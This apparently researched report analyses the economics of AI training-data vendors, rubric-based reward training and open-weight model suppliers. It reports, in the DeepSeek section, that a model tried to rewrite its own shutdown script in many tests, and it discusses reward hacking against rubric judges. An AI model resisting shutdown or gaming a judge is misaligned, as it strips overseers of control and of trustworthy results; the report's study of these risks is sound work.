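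The ruling may not be final. In October Ross asked for an extension until 3 November to seek a rehearing (PayAuthors, *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing*, 2026). It has since asked all the court's active judges to reconsider the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). Ross went out of business years ago, so the outcome matters more to other companies.

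### Renewals and prices

The argument that incumbents will lose depends on who controls the software where people start their work. For decades, lawyers and analysts started in the vendor's software, which let the vendor add products and raise prices. If they start in an AI tool instead, the vendor becomes one of several suppliers behind it. The customer then needs fewer user licenses, uses a cheap open model to build its own version of the repackaged public data, and asks to buy only the exclusive data. Vendors with overlapping data end up competing on the price of each request. This could happen even if AI models are no better than Westlaw at legal research. Good revenue in 2026 doesn't contradict the argument, since most customers are still on contracts they signed earlier.

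The opposite case treats data and models as complements. A model that writes and reasons better is still useless for a court filing if it cites an overturned judgment, so each improvement in general models makes the correct record worth more. This is Kremer's point about weak links, with the vendor supplying the part that would otherwise be weak. Agents may also look up far more records than people do. Vendors can also train models on material that the Ross ruling makes risky for competitors to copy. Thomson Reuters already trains its own products on its headnotes. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational* (2026) argued during the falls that it was irrational to sell shares in the owners of legal data.

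| | If incumbents lose | If incumbents gain |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals | Most customers renew, but for fewer users and without the extras | Customers renew and add access for their AI tools |
| Price per user | Rises for a while to make up for lost users, then falls | Matters less as income from use grows |
| Price per request | Falls towards the cheapest vendor's | Holds, because few vendors have the same data |
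| Training rights | Customers get them cheaply, or train on public data | Vendors refuse them or charge several years' fees |
| Revenue growth | Slows over two or three years as contracts come up | Stays near the 5% to 10% of late 2026 |

The cases differ mainly on how much of a vendor's revenue comes from data that nobody else has. Thomson Reuters and RELX each own a large legal database, so a law firm can use an offer from one to bargain with the other, but few companies could build a third. Share prices and company accounts are available from more sources, and a vendor that mainly repackages them has less protection than one that runs the market that produces the prices. LSEG does both, and its Markets division grew 12.5% in the third quarter, more than twice as fast as Data & Analytics.

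Renewals will show sooner than total revenue which case is closer to the truth, but vendors seldom publish the number of users per contract. If contracts run for three years, the last ones customers signed before the February falls will come up for renewal in early 2029.

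## The companies that sell training data and expert labels

Training-data vendors sell material that teaches a model how to do a task, such as labels, expert answers and scoring guides, whereas Thomson Reuters and LSEG sell facts that a model can look up. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor are among the best-known training-data vendors. They grew by serving the labs that build general models, so they are awkward suppliers for a company that wants its own narrow model to stay ahead of those labs' models.

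### Labels, guides and environments

The simplest product is a label, such as a person's judgment of whether an email is a complaint or which of two answers is better. Surge specialises in experts' preferences between answers, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026).

Models soon learned what non-experts could teach them, so vendors began to recruit people with rarer skills. Jason Droege, then Scale's interim chief executive, called the new work "skill capture", in which experts show how senior professionals reason. He estimated that 15% of Scale's contributors held PhDs and about 60% had at least a bachelor's degree (TBPN Digest, 2025). Brendan Foody, who runs Mercor, said in TBPN Digest's *Mercor CEO Brendan Foody* (2025) that demand was moving from academics to working doctors, lawyers and bankers, who can judge a model on the tasks of their jobs.

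These professionals write example answers and scoring guides (rubrics) that list what a good answer must contain. Vendors also build practice environments, which are working copies of business software. A model might have to issue a refund in a copy of an accounting system, and a program then checks whether the accounts are right. Cursor built an environment like this for its own editor. Mercor bought Deeptune, a specialist in these environments, in July 2026. Foody (2026) says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

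### How a scoring guide becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from Scale, describe the basic method. Each question comes with its own list of criteria, and each criterion has a weight. A second model, the judge, reads an answer and decides which criteria it meets. The reward is

r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

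An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and one for avoiding a serious mistake 0.9. Suppose a patient taking warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee, and the model generates three answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause bleeding | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
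| Suggests a safer painkiller | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains why the drugs interact | 0.3 | No | No | Yes |
| Avoids telling the patient to stop taking warfarin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90 | 1.6 / 2.9 = 0.55 | 1.3 / 2.9 = 0.45 |

The average reward is 0.63. Under GRPO, the method that Bridgewater and Cursor started from, training makes answers like A more likely and answers like B and C less likely. A pass-or-fail test would have given all three answers zero, so the model would have learned nothing from them.

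The weights are hard to get right. If answer C had also suggested a safer painkiller, it would have scored 0.69, well above answer B, despite telling a patient to stop an essential drug. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle, and got their best results by showing the judge the whole guide and asking for one overall score.

### Scale after Meta's investment

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale, for about $15 billion according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) and $14.3 billion according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI research. Scale had been labelling data for Meta's competitors, including Google and OpenAI.

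Meta's stake in Scale carried no votes and gave it no formal control. But an order for training data shows what a lab's next model can't yet do, and few labs would want a company partly owned by a rival to know that. Several of Scale's longtime clients paused their work with it, and about a month later Scale cut roughly 14% of its staff, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*.

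Some of that work may have gone to Mercor, whose annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million in September, or about 28% a month. Foody said in June that Mercor had already been growing by 45% a month for a year, so departures from Scale probably explain only part of the rise.

Scale's total revenue rose from $870 million in 2024 to just under $1 billion in 2025, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Droege had shifted investment from labelling to building AI applications for governments and for companies such as Ernst & Young and Cisco. In July 2026 Scale AI (2026) named BP and Mayo Clinic as new customers, and Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) reported that Scale's applications business was on track to overtake its data business within 18 months.

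In December Scale laid off dozens of people from the team that serves labs such as OpenAI and Google. At least some labs were therefore still buying from Scale, but the company no longer expects them to provide most of its growth.

### Mercor's revenue and what the experts get

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that came from companies that make general models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, which develop open models. In November investors valued Mercor at $20 billion.

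These revenue figures include the money that Mercor passes on to its experts, about two thirds of the total. A buyer therefore pays roughly $150 for work that earns the expert $100. The experts' share for the half-year was about $410 million. Foody describes a network of more than five million experts who get paid to train models. Spread over five million people, $410 million is $82 each, so most of them must have done little or no work in that period.

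The markup helps show what a scoring guide costs a company that wants to train its own model. Harvey used about 1,750 simulated legal assignments. If a lawyer needed ten hours to prepare each one and the buyer paid $150 an hour, the set would cost about $2.6 million. Smaller sets can also have some effect. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with about seven expert criteria each, which would cost about $60,000 at the same rate and one hour per prompt. Training on four fifths of them raised the average score on the rest from 0.756 to 0.795. That small gain is probably overstated, because the researchers picked the best of ten versions using the same questions on which they reported the result.

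### Which weak spots attract money

Foody says a model can lack knowledge of how a task is done, a gap many buyers share, and of how a particular company does it, a gap specific to that company.

Suppose good training data for fixing a model's weakness costs $3 million. If 5,000 customers would each pay a lab $2,000 more a year for a model without the weakness, the lab could earn $10 million a year by fixing it. If the weakness matters only to one bank, which values the fix at $500,000, no lab will spend the $3 million. The bank might still fix it by starting from an open model and buying $200,000 of labels for its own documents, since the model only has to handle the bank's version of the task. Models' weakness with C3 AI's Type System is of this second kind.

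Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives a rough idea of how unevenly the labs have spread their attention. It links 29 public tests of AI agents to tasks in American jobs, and counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more test questions.

| Job family | Occupations covered |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Legal | 5 of 7 |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 |
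| Sales | 6 of 22 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |
| All 22 families | 208 of 923 |

The number of buyers alone can't explain this pattern, since plenty of hospitals would pay for a better model. Code is also easier to score automatically than patient care. The map covers only public tests that models have not yet mastered, so a gap in it doesn't prove that models are weak there. Mercor also sells tests, so it gains from showing that more are needed.

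Work on shared weak spots currently brings in nearly all the money, but Mercor expects that to change. According to 茄子, it forecasts that AI start-ups and large companies will bring in more than the labs by 2028, and that the labs' share will be below a third by 2030. Mercor already lists Citi, the investment firm Blue Owl and the expense platform Ramp as customers.

The 2028 forecast is ambitious. Mercor expects annualised revenue of $2.8 billion at the end of 2026. If 91% of that still comes from labs, all other customers together pay about $250 million. Even if the labs' spending stopped growing, the other customers' spending would have to grow tenfold in two years to overtake it. Scale's shift looks quicker, but it comes from building applications, so it is weak evidence of how many companies will buy labels and guides.

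### What models can already do without experts

Synthetic data, which models generate, directly threatens vendors because it could replace the guides. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 medical questions with several kinds of reward. They then scored it on HealthBench, a test with criteria that physicians wrote.

| What the training used | Score |
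|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate, with no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| A judge model with no guide | 23.9% |
| A judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Guides from a model that saw no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Guides that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Guides from a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |

Guides written by a model alone produced about two thirds of the 12-point gain over having no guide. Adding reference answers, which stand in for an expert's judgment, produced the rest. Having experts write every criterion by hand added nothing further. An expert might therefore need to supply only a good answer, which would mean fewer paid hours per question. The result is more credible because Scale, which published it, sells such work.

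Public text covers medicine well, however, so a strong model has already learned most of what a medical guide should contain. The same model can't write a useful guide to C3's private programming system or to what one fund considers a relevant article. Physicians also wrote the test that showed whether the synthetic guides worked.

AI models have already taken over the marking of other models' answers. Checking ten criteria on 16 attempts at each of 3,500 questions takes 560,000 decisions for one pass through the data. At a minute each, people would need more than 9,000 hours. So far this has probably helped vendors, because automated marking lets each marking guide be used thousands of times. Judge models also need the guides. When Gunjal and colleagues asked judge models to choose between an answer that practitioners had approved and an altered version, a guide made judges of every size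 more accurate, and the small ones improved most.

The weakness of training against a judge is that it pushes the model towards whatever the judge accepts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the score as a proxy for quality, so a rising score alone can't show that the answers have improved. An expert has to read a sample of them. The database team in the Bridgewater case found that nearly a third of the queries its grader accepted did not match the reference.

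Practice environments could remove people from more of the process, because a program can check the final state of an accounting system without a judge. But someone who knows the job still has to choose realistic tasks and define success. Mercor bought Deeptune partly as a hedge against this change, and argues that high-stakes fields such as law will still need human experts.

The other threat is that customers use their own people. Bridgewater found that labels from outside non-experts were often wrong, and Fin and Cursor get signals from their own customers at almost no cost. Faisal writes that the largest labs are also doing more of their data work in-house. But Mercor's income from labs has grown so quickly that this can't yet be shrinking the market.

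A company's own experts know its conventions, but their time is expensive. If a lawyer could bill clients $600 an hour, 1,000 hours of labelling would cost the firm $600,000 in lost fees, compared with $150,000 for contractors at the rate above. Contractors are the better choice for skills that any competent lawyer has. For the firm's own conventions, labels from people who don't know them may be worse than no labels.

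### When the vendor also serves the labs

A company that buys training data from Mercor has the same supplier as the labs whose models it has to beat. Foody presents this as an advantage, writing that labs and companies use the same experts and methods and that "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other."

A vendor like Mercor can help a lab without handing over another customer's data. Suppose a bank orders 1,000 scoring guides for reviewing loan agreements. The vendor learns that general models fail at this work, finds lawyers who are good at it and works out how to write the guides. It can then offer a lab a new set on the same subject, written by the same lawyers, without copying any of the bank's guides.

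In the notation used for BloombergGPT, the narrow model's lead is b + Δ − g(t), and the lab's data purchase makes g(t) grow faster. If the bank's model leads by 6.5 points, as Bridgewater's did, and general models gain 4 points a year on the task, the lead lasts about 20 months. Doubling the general models' rate of improvement with the new data would shorten that to about ten.

Mercor may recover part of the loss because it also sells to developers of open models. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that it wants Chinese model developers as customers too. Better open models raise b the next time the bank retrains, but they also raise it for the bank's competitors.

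The risk is greatest for skills that many companies need, because labs will pay for those. A guide to one bank's approval rules has little value to a lab. The bank can buy general legal skill from a vendor and have its own staff write the guides that depend on its rules. It can also ask the vendor for ownership of any guides the vendor writes, a ban on reusing them, and a period in which the same experts may not do similar work for a lab. That last term would be hard to get from a vendor that earns most of its revenue from labs.

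Refusing to deal with vendors doesn't fully protect a company's knowledge either. According to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, most of Mercor's contractors once worked at law firms, investment banks and similarly secretive businesses, and some still have their day jobs. Foody said that Mercor tells contractors not to upload documents from former employers, but conceded that breaches were possible. A former employee can also pass on a lot legitimately, for example by describing what a good credit memo looks like.

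Vendors can also lose data in security breaches. Meta stopped working with Mercor after an attack in March 2026 and hadn't resumed by July. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost a customer because of the breach. A company that sends a vendor its contracts or support logs for labelling relies on the vendor's security as well as its promises. Removing names and amounts first offers some protection, but can make the documents less useful for training.

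## The suppliers of open models and how the gains are divided

A company that doesn't trust a training-data vendor can have its own experts write the labels, but few companies can afford to train their own base model. Bridgewater started from Alibaba's Qwen, Harvey and Cursor from Moonshot's Kimi, and AT&T from Google's Gemma. The models they can build next depend on whether developers keep publishing strong weights, and on the conditions those developers attach.

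### Why developers publish weights

| Developer | Open-weight models | What the developer sells |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi | Paid access to its models |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek | Paid access to its models |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen | Cloud computing, including hosted Qwen |
| Meta (US) | Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open | Advertising, paid access to Muse |
| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron | Chips |
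| Amazon (US) | Ergo | Cloud computing, paid access to its Nova models |

Nvidia, Amazon and Alibaba probably have the simplest reason to release open models. Anyone who runs a model needs chips and servers, so a free model increases demand for what these companies sell. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Alibaba earns money when customers run Qwen on its cloud. It also cites a count by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen.

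Meta has reversed its policy on open weights twice. According to Fortune (2026), its open Llama models gave it influence over other developers, while rivals earned more by selling access. In April 2026 Meta kept the weights of a new model, Muse Spark, to itself. It returned to open weights in August with the smaller Muse Glimmer and in October with Muse Spark Open. Meta also gives API customers a discount if they let it train on the data they send. Tunguz calculates that the discount is 92%, or $1.24 per million tokens, which implies prices of about $1.35 without the discount and $0.11 with it.

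Moonshot and DeepSeek take a bigger risk, because any hosting company can run their models and undercut them on price. In return, they probably reach customers who would never send data to a Chinese company's servers. DeepSeek also argues that open weights speed up research and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

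### How far open models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in days. On day t, an open model with score s trails by

lag(t) = t − T(s),

where T(s) is the day on which a publicly available closed model first scored at least s. The scores come from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models across several years.

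On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 93 days earlier. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and trailed by 177 days.

Comparisons made on the day an open model is released show the lag at its smallest, because it then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. If developers replaced the best open model every 60 days, and each new one trailed by 64 days on release, the lag would average 94 days.

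Other measurements of general ability give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data on the length of task that a model can finish half the time. Closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones did, and their task length doubled every 5.5 months, so the lag was

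log₂(1.74) × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months.

Mozilla also found that open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. In Raschka's figures, however, the gap hasn't narrowed steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 trailed by 71 days on release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 days in early 2025 and Kimi K3 by 95 days in 2026.

The gap is wider on some tests. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model for public test questions, which can also leak into training data. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity too. AT&T's estimate of 6 to 10 months is closer to the private-test figures, as one would expect from a company testing models on its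 own work.

A company that fine-tunes for a separable task can usually accept a four-month lag. If general models gain 4 points a year on the task, the lag lowers the starting score by about 1.3 points, while Bridgewater's labels added 39.9. The lag matters more in chained work such as coding, where the base model has to be good at nearly every step.

### The conditions on Meta's model

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that uses 42 billion of them for each token. Anyone can download the weights, but Meta wrote its own licence for them, with "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free." The wording implies that some commercial users can't use it for free. The headline of Chen (2026), *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course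 with conditions*, also mentions conditions.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence, which affected only a handful of Meta's largest competitors. A threshold can also apply to much smaller companies, as Cursor found with Kimi K2.5.

Terms like these let a developer charge large companies for the model and give it to small ones for free. The small companies test the model, write tools for it and train people to use it, which makes it more attractive to the large ones. A growing company may fine-tune the model while it qualifies for free use and then outgrow the free terms. By then it has built its tests and software around the model, so the developer can ask for roughly what switching to another model would cost.

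Meta's smaller model carries no such risk. Hugging Face (2026) reports that Meta distilled Muse into Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model released under Apache 2.0. Alibaba also split its terms by model size with Qwen 3.8-Max. Many companies with narrow tasks can use the small model. Fin's fine-tuned Qwen3, for example, had 14 billion parameters and matched GPT-4.1 at condensing customers' questions. A company that wants a coding agent or a legal assistant will more often need the large model and have to accept its terms.

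### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk policy under which it may offer a model through its own service but keep the weights private. The safety filters on DeepSeek's servers aren't part of the weights, so the company now decides on the two kinds of release separately. If it plans to publish a model's weights, it tests the model without the filters. About a week earlier, according to ChinaTechNews, the safety organisation Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

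DeepSeek's AI risk management policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. For each risk, DeepSeek places a model in one of three tiers by comparing it with models already available (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | Requirements for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
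| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further analysis against fixed limits on risk, strict safeguards, committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Evidence of an ample margin between the remaining risk and those limits, committee approval |

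The committee has at least seven members, from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts.

Because the tiers are relative, a model that sets a new open-weight record in any of the four areas needs the committee's approval. An L3 model drops to L2 when a lab releases a stronger closed model, and to L1 when another developer publishes stronger weights. Open models trail closed ones by three or four months, so the policy will probably delay DeepSeek's strongest weights more often than it blocks them. But if every open developer adopted the same rule, none could rely on another to publish stronger weights first, and progress in open models would depend on how readily the committees approved L2 releases.

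Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Here both may favor keeping the model closed, since customers who can't download DeepSeek's best model may pay to use it through the API. They would no longer be able to train it themselves or keep a version for as long as they like.

The policy isn't based on a model's skill at ordinary office work. A model for sorting invoices is unlikely to set a record for cyberattack ability, but a very strong coding model might. Companies that need a coding agent are therefore the most likely to wait.

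### Restricting Chinese models

Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that some American politicians have also talked of banning open models because of rivalry with China. It says Nvidia and other companies defended the models. Xu and colleagues recount that in July a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued that open weights strengthen competition and keep customers from getting locked in. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

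Supporters of restrictions argue that a Chinese model could contain flaws or political bias that a buyer would struggle to find, and that American companies would come to depend on a foreign supplier. Opponents usually reply that a company running the weights on its own servers sends nothing to China. A restriction would also push American companies towards weaker models. On Raschka's index, Ergo trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by 14 points, or about three months.

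What a company that already has the weights would lose depends on the form of the restriction.

| Restriction | What the company keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| No new downloads | Its copy of the model and everything it has trained | Later versions |
| No hosting by American cloud companies | Its copy, if it has its own GPUs | The option of paying a host by the token |
| No use in government contracts | Its private customers | Government work, or the cost of running a second model for it |
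| No commercial use at all | Its labels, tests and training software | The model and every version it has trained from it |

Even under a complete ban, the company could retrain on an American model. It couldn't transfer a LoRA add-on, because training fits the add-on to one model's weight matrices, but it could reuse its examples and graders. It would have to do another training run and another round of testing, and it would start from a somewhat weaker model.

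A ban on using Chinese models would also have to define which models count as Chinese. Cursor says it did most of the computation behind Composer 2.5 itself, but the model began as Kimi K2.5. If the ban covered derived models, Cursor's customers would lose Composer, and if it exempted them, companies could easily avoid it with a little fine-tuning.

### What closed labs can still charge

Supporters of open models often argue that they cap what closed labs can charge. Suppose a customer values a completed task at v. A closed model completes it with probability q_c and an open one with probability q_o, at a price of p_o per attempt. The most the customer should pay for an attempt with the closed model is

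p_max = p_o + (q_c − q_o) × v.

Suppose a task is worth $10, the closed model succeeds 95% of the time, and the open model succeeds 90% of the time and costs 10 cents. The closed lab can then charge up to 60 cents. Once the open model also reaches 95%, the limit falls to 10 cents. But if a task is worth $200 and the closed model succeeds 70% of the time against 40% for the open one, the customer should pay up to $60 more for the closed model. Open models therefore limit closed labs' prices most on the tasks that open models already do well.

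Prices fit this pattern fairly well. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that costs fall steeply once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Anthropic charged the same for Claude Opus 4.7 as for Opus 4.6, and OpenAI doubled its price per token from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, so better open models had not forced either lab to cut the price of its newest model. The labs have less power over older work. AT&T expects to move any use it built on a closed model more than a year ago off that model.

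*Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), from The Stochastic Parrot, a site that runs its analyses automatically, compared the listed prices of 358 models on OpenRouter between May 2023 and November 2026. The median closed model cost 5.6 times as much as the median open one. If open models were pulling all closed prices down, that ratio should have shrunk. It grew by an estimated 20% or so a year, but the range runs from a 23% fall to an 86% rise, so the data are too noisy to show whether it grew or shrank. The comparison also gives popular and almost unused models equal weight and doesn't match models by ability.

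Closed labs also compete at the low end of the market. In Noeri's finance and law test, GPT-6.2 Sol cost less than half as much per task as Noeri's specialised open model but scored far lower.

Some closed suppliers have also begun to offer part of what open weights provide. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 while keeping its strongest models closed. Amazon's Nova Forge gives customers a partly trained Nova model and lets them mix their own data with Amazon's during training, a form of replay. A company that downloads an open-weight model rarely gets the original training data, so it usually has to imitate this with substitute text. Nova Forge customers, however, give up the ability to move their model to another host. Amazon now earns money whether customers choose Nova Forge or open weights, since it publishes Ergo and rents out the servers for both.

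### Hosts, routers and chip makers

Hosts sell access to models that other companies paid to develop. Seven API platforms offered Muse Spark Open on the day Meta released it. If a host served 10 trillion tokens a day, a profit of one cent per million tokens would earn it $36.5 million a year. But that profit is hard to keep, because several hosts sell the same weights and a router can send the next request to a cheaper host. Hosts therefore try to compete on speed and services such as fine-tuning.

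Companies that run routers can lose revenue when customers switch to cheaper open models. If a router charges 5% of token spending and a customer moves $100 of work from closed models to open ones at the median price difference, the customer's spending falls to about $18 and the router's fee falls from $5 to 89 cents. The router earns more only if lower prices lead the customer to use more than 5.6 times as many tokens. Large customers can also build their own routers, as AT&T did.

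Chip makers are in a safer position because every model needs hardware, whoever trained it. Open weights also give smaller chip makers a chance to compete, since a customer can run the same model on several kinds of chip. Meta released Muse Spark Open with optimisations for AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia hardware, and AT&T runs its telecom model on AMD chips.

Meta particularly promoted Apple's computers. Two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each can hold the whole model if each parameter takes one byte. For each token they write, the machines have to read the 42 billion parameters it uses, or 42 GB. At 1.2 TB per second, with the two machines taking turns, they can write at most about 29 tokens per second, which is enough for one programmer who wants to keep code private. By comparison, AT&T's 45 billion tokens a day, including input, average about 520,000 per second.

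### A bargain between developer and specialist

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models how a general developer and a specialist would divide the gains if they had a contract. They first agree on the developer's share of revenue, δ. The developer then raises the model's performance to a level a, and the specialist adds x. Each pays its own costs, and revenue depends on the final performance, a + x.

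Suppose that each point of performance brings in $1 million, that reaching a costs the developer a²/80 and that adding x costs the specialist x²/40, both in millions of dollars. Their profits are

developer: δ(a + x) − a²/80
specialist: (1 − δ)(a + x) − x²/40.

The developer and the specialist each keep improving the model until the next point costs as much as their share of the revenue from it. The developer's next point costs a/40, so it stops at a = 40δ. The specialist's next point costs x/20, so it stops at x = 20(1 − δ).

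| Developer's share | Developer's points | Specialist's points | Revenue ($ million) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| One third | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Two thirds | 26.7 | 6.7 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 10 |
| All | 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

In this example, the specialist earns the most profit by giving the developer a third of the revenue, because the developer then builds a better model. Their combined profit is highest when the developer gets two thirds. Raising the developer's share above one third helps the developer and hurts the specialist, so the split depends on their bargaining power. Laufer and colleagues find that two companies may agree to share profits even when one has much higher costs than the other.

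A developer that publishes its weights under a permissive licence gets no share of the revenue, so the model predicts that it will build nothing. Alibaba builds Qwen anyway because it earns money elsewhere. If the developer in the example also earns h for each point of performance from other business, such as hosting or chips, it builds up to a = 40h. When h is half a million dollars, the developer supplies 20 points for free. The specialist adds 20 of its own and keeps all the revenue, which leaves it a profit of $30 million, far more than it would earn under any bargain with the developer.

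However, everyone else gets the same 20 points from the open model. If a rival sells that model without fine-tuning at close to cost, customers won't pay the specialist for those 20 points. The specialist then earns $20 million for its own improvement and keeps $10 million after costs. The other $20 million goes to customers through lower prices. If a rival can adapt the model equally well, the specialist loses the $10 million too.

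Laufer and colleagues find that a specialist will contribute to the model, free-ride by using it as it is, or abstain. The specialist has the same options when the weights are free, but doesn't have to negotiate. C3 AI contributes when it trains a model on its Type System, and AT&T free-rides when it sends summaries to an unmodified open model. The paper's full bargaining model applies better to contracts in which the developer charges for use, such as Nova Forge or the paid terms that Meta's licence seems to allow.

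### Openness as a way to keep customers

Xu and colleagues ask why a developer would choose to be open when a competitor is about to arrive. In their model, a developer sets a fee and decides how much to publish to help customers adapt its model. A customer company then adapts the model and gains experience with it. In the next period, an entrant offers another model, and the company can switch. Publishing more encourages companies to use the developer's model now, but some of the published tools also make the entrant's model easier to adopt.

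Suppose experience with the first model would save the company $2 million on its next round of adaptation if it stays with that model's developer. If it switches, the first developer's published tools would save it up to $5 million, in proportion to how open that developer has been. With equal fees, the company stays only if openness is 40% or less. If experience is worth $3 million, the limit rises to 60%.

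The developer's best strategy depends on how much the company learns from using the model. When the company learns little, the developer will lose the customer whatever it does, so it publishes everything and charges a high fee while it can (Xu and colleagues call this Harvest). When the company learns more, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts openness (Defend). When the company learns more still, the developer cuts the fee, so that the company uses the model heavily and builds up enough experience to stay despite greater openness (Dominate). Openness therefore falls and then rises as the company learns more.

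The paper also warns of an "openness trap". If a government requires full openness, a developer that would have chosen Dominate can no longer keep the customer, so it raises its fee, and the company may adapt the model less. This result depends on the developer being able to raise its fee. Models under the MIT or Apache licence have no fee, and the licence can't be withdrawn from copies that companies already hold, so the developer could respond only by putting conditions on its next model or keeping it closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark in April. The same limitation applies to the paper's finding that a subsidy can lead a developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy.

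The part about experience applies whether or not the weights are free, and the cases suggest that much of that experience transfers easily from one model to another. The database team that included an AIA Labs researcher switched from Qwen to Kimi with the same corrected data, and C3 AI has moved its training process across five generations of models. Xu and colleagues find that a developer has more trouble keeping customers whose experience transfers easily, and that the openness trap can then disappear. A company that keeps its labels, graders and tests independent of any one model can therefore more easily refuse a new fee or leave a supplier that stops publishing its weights.
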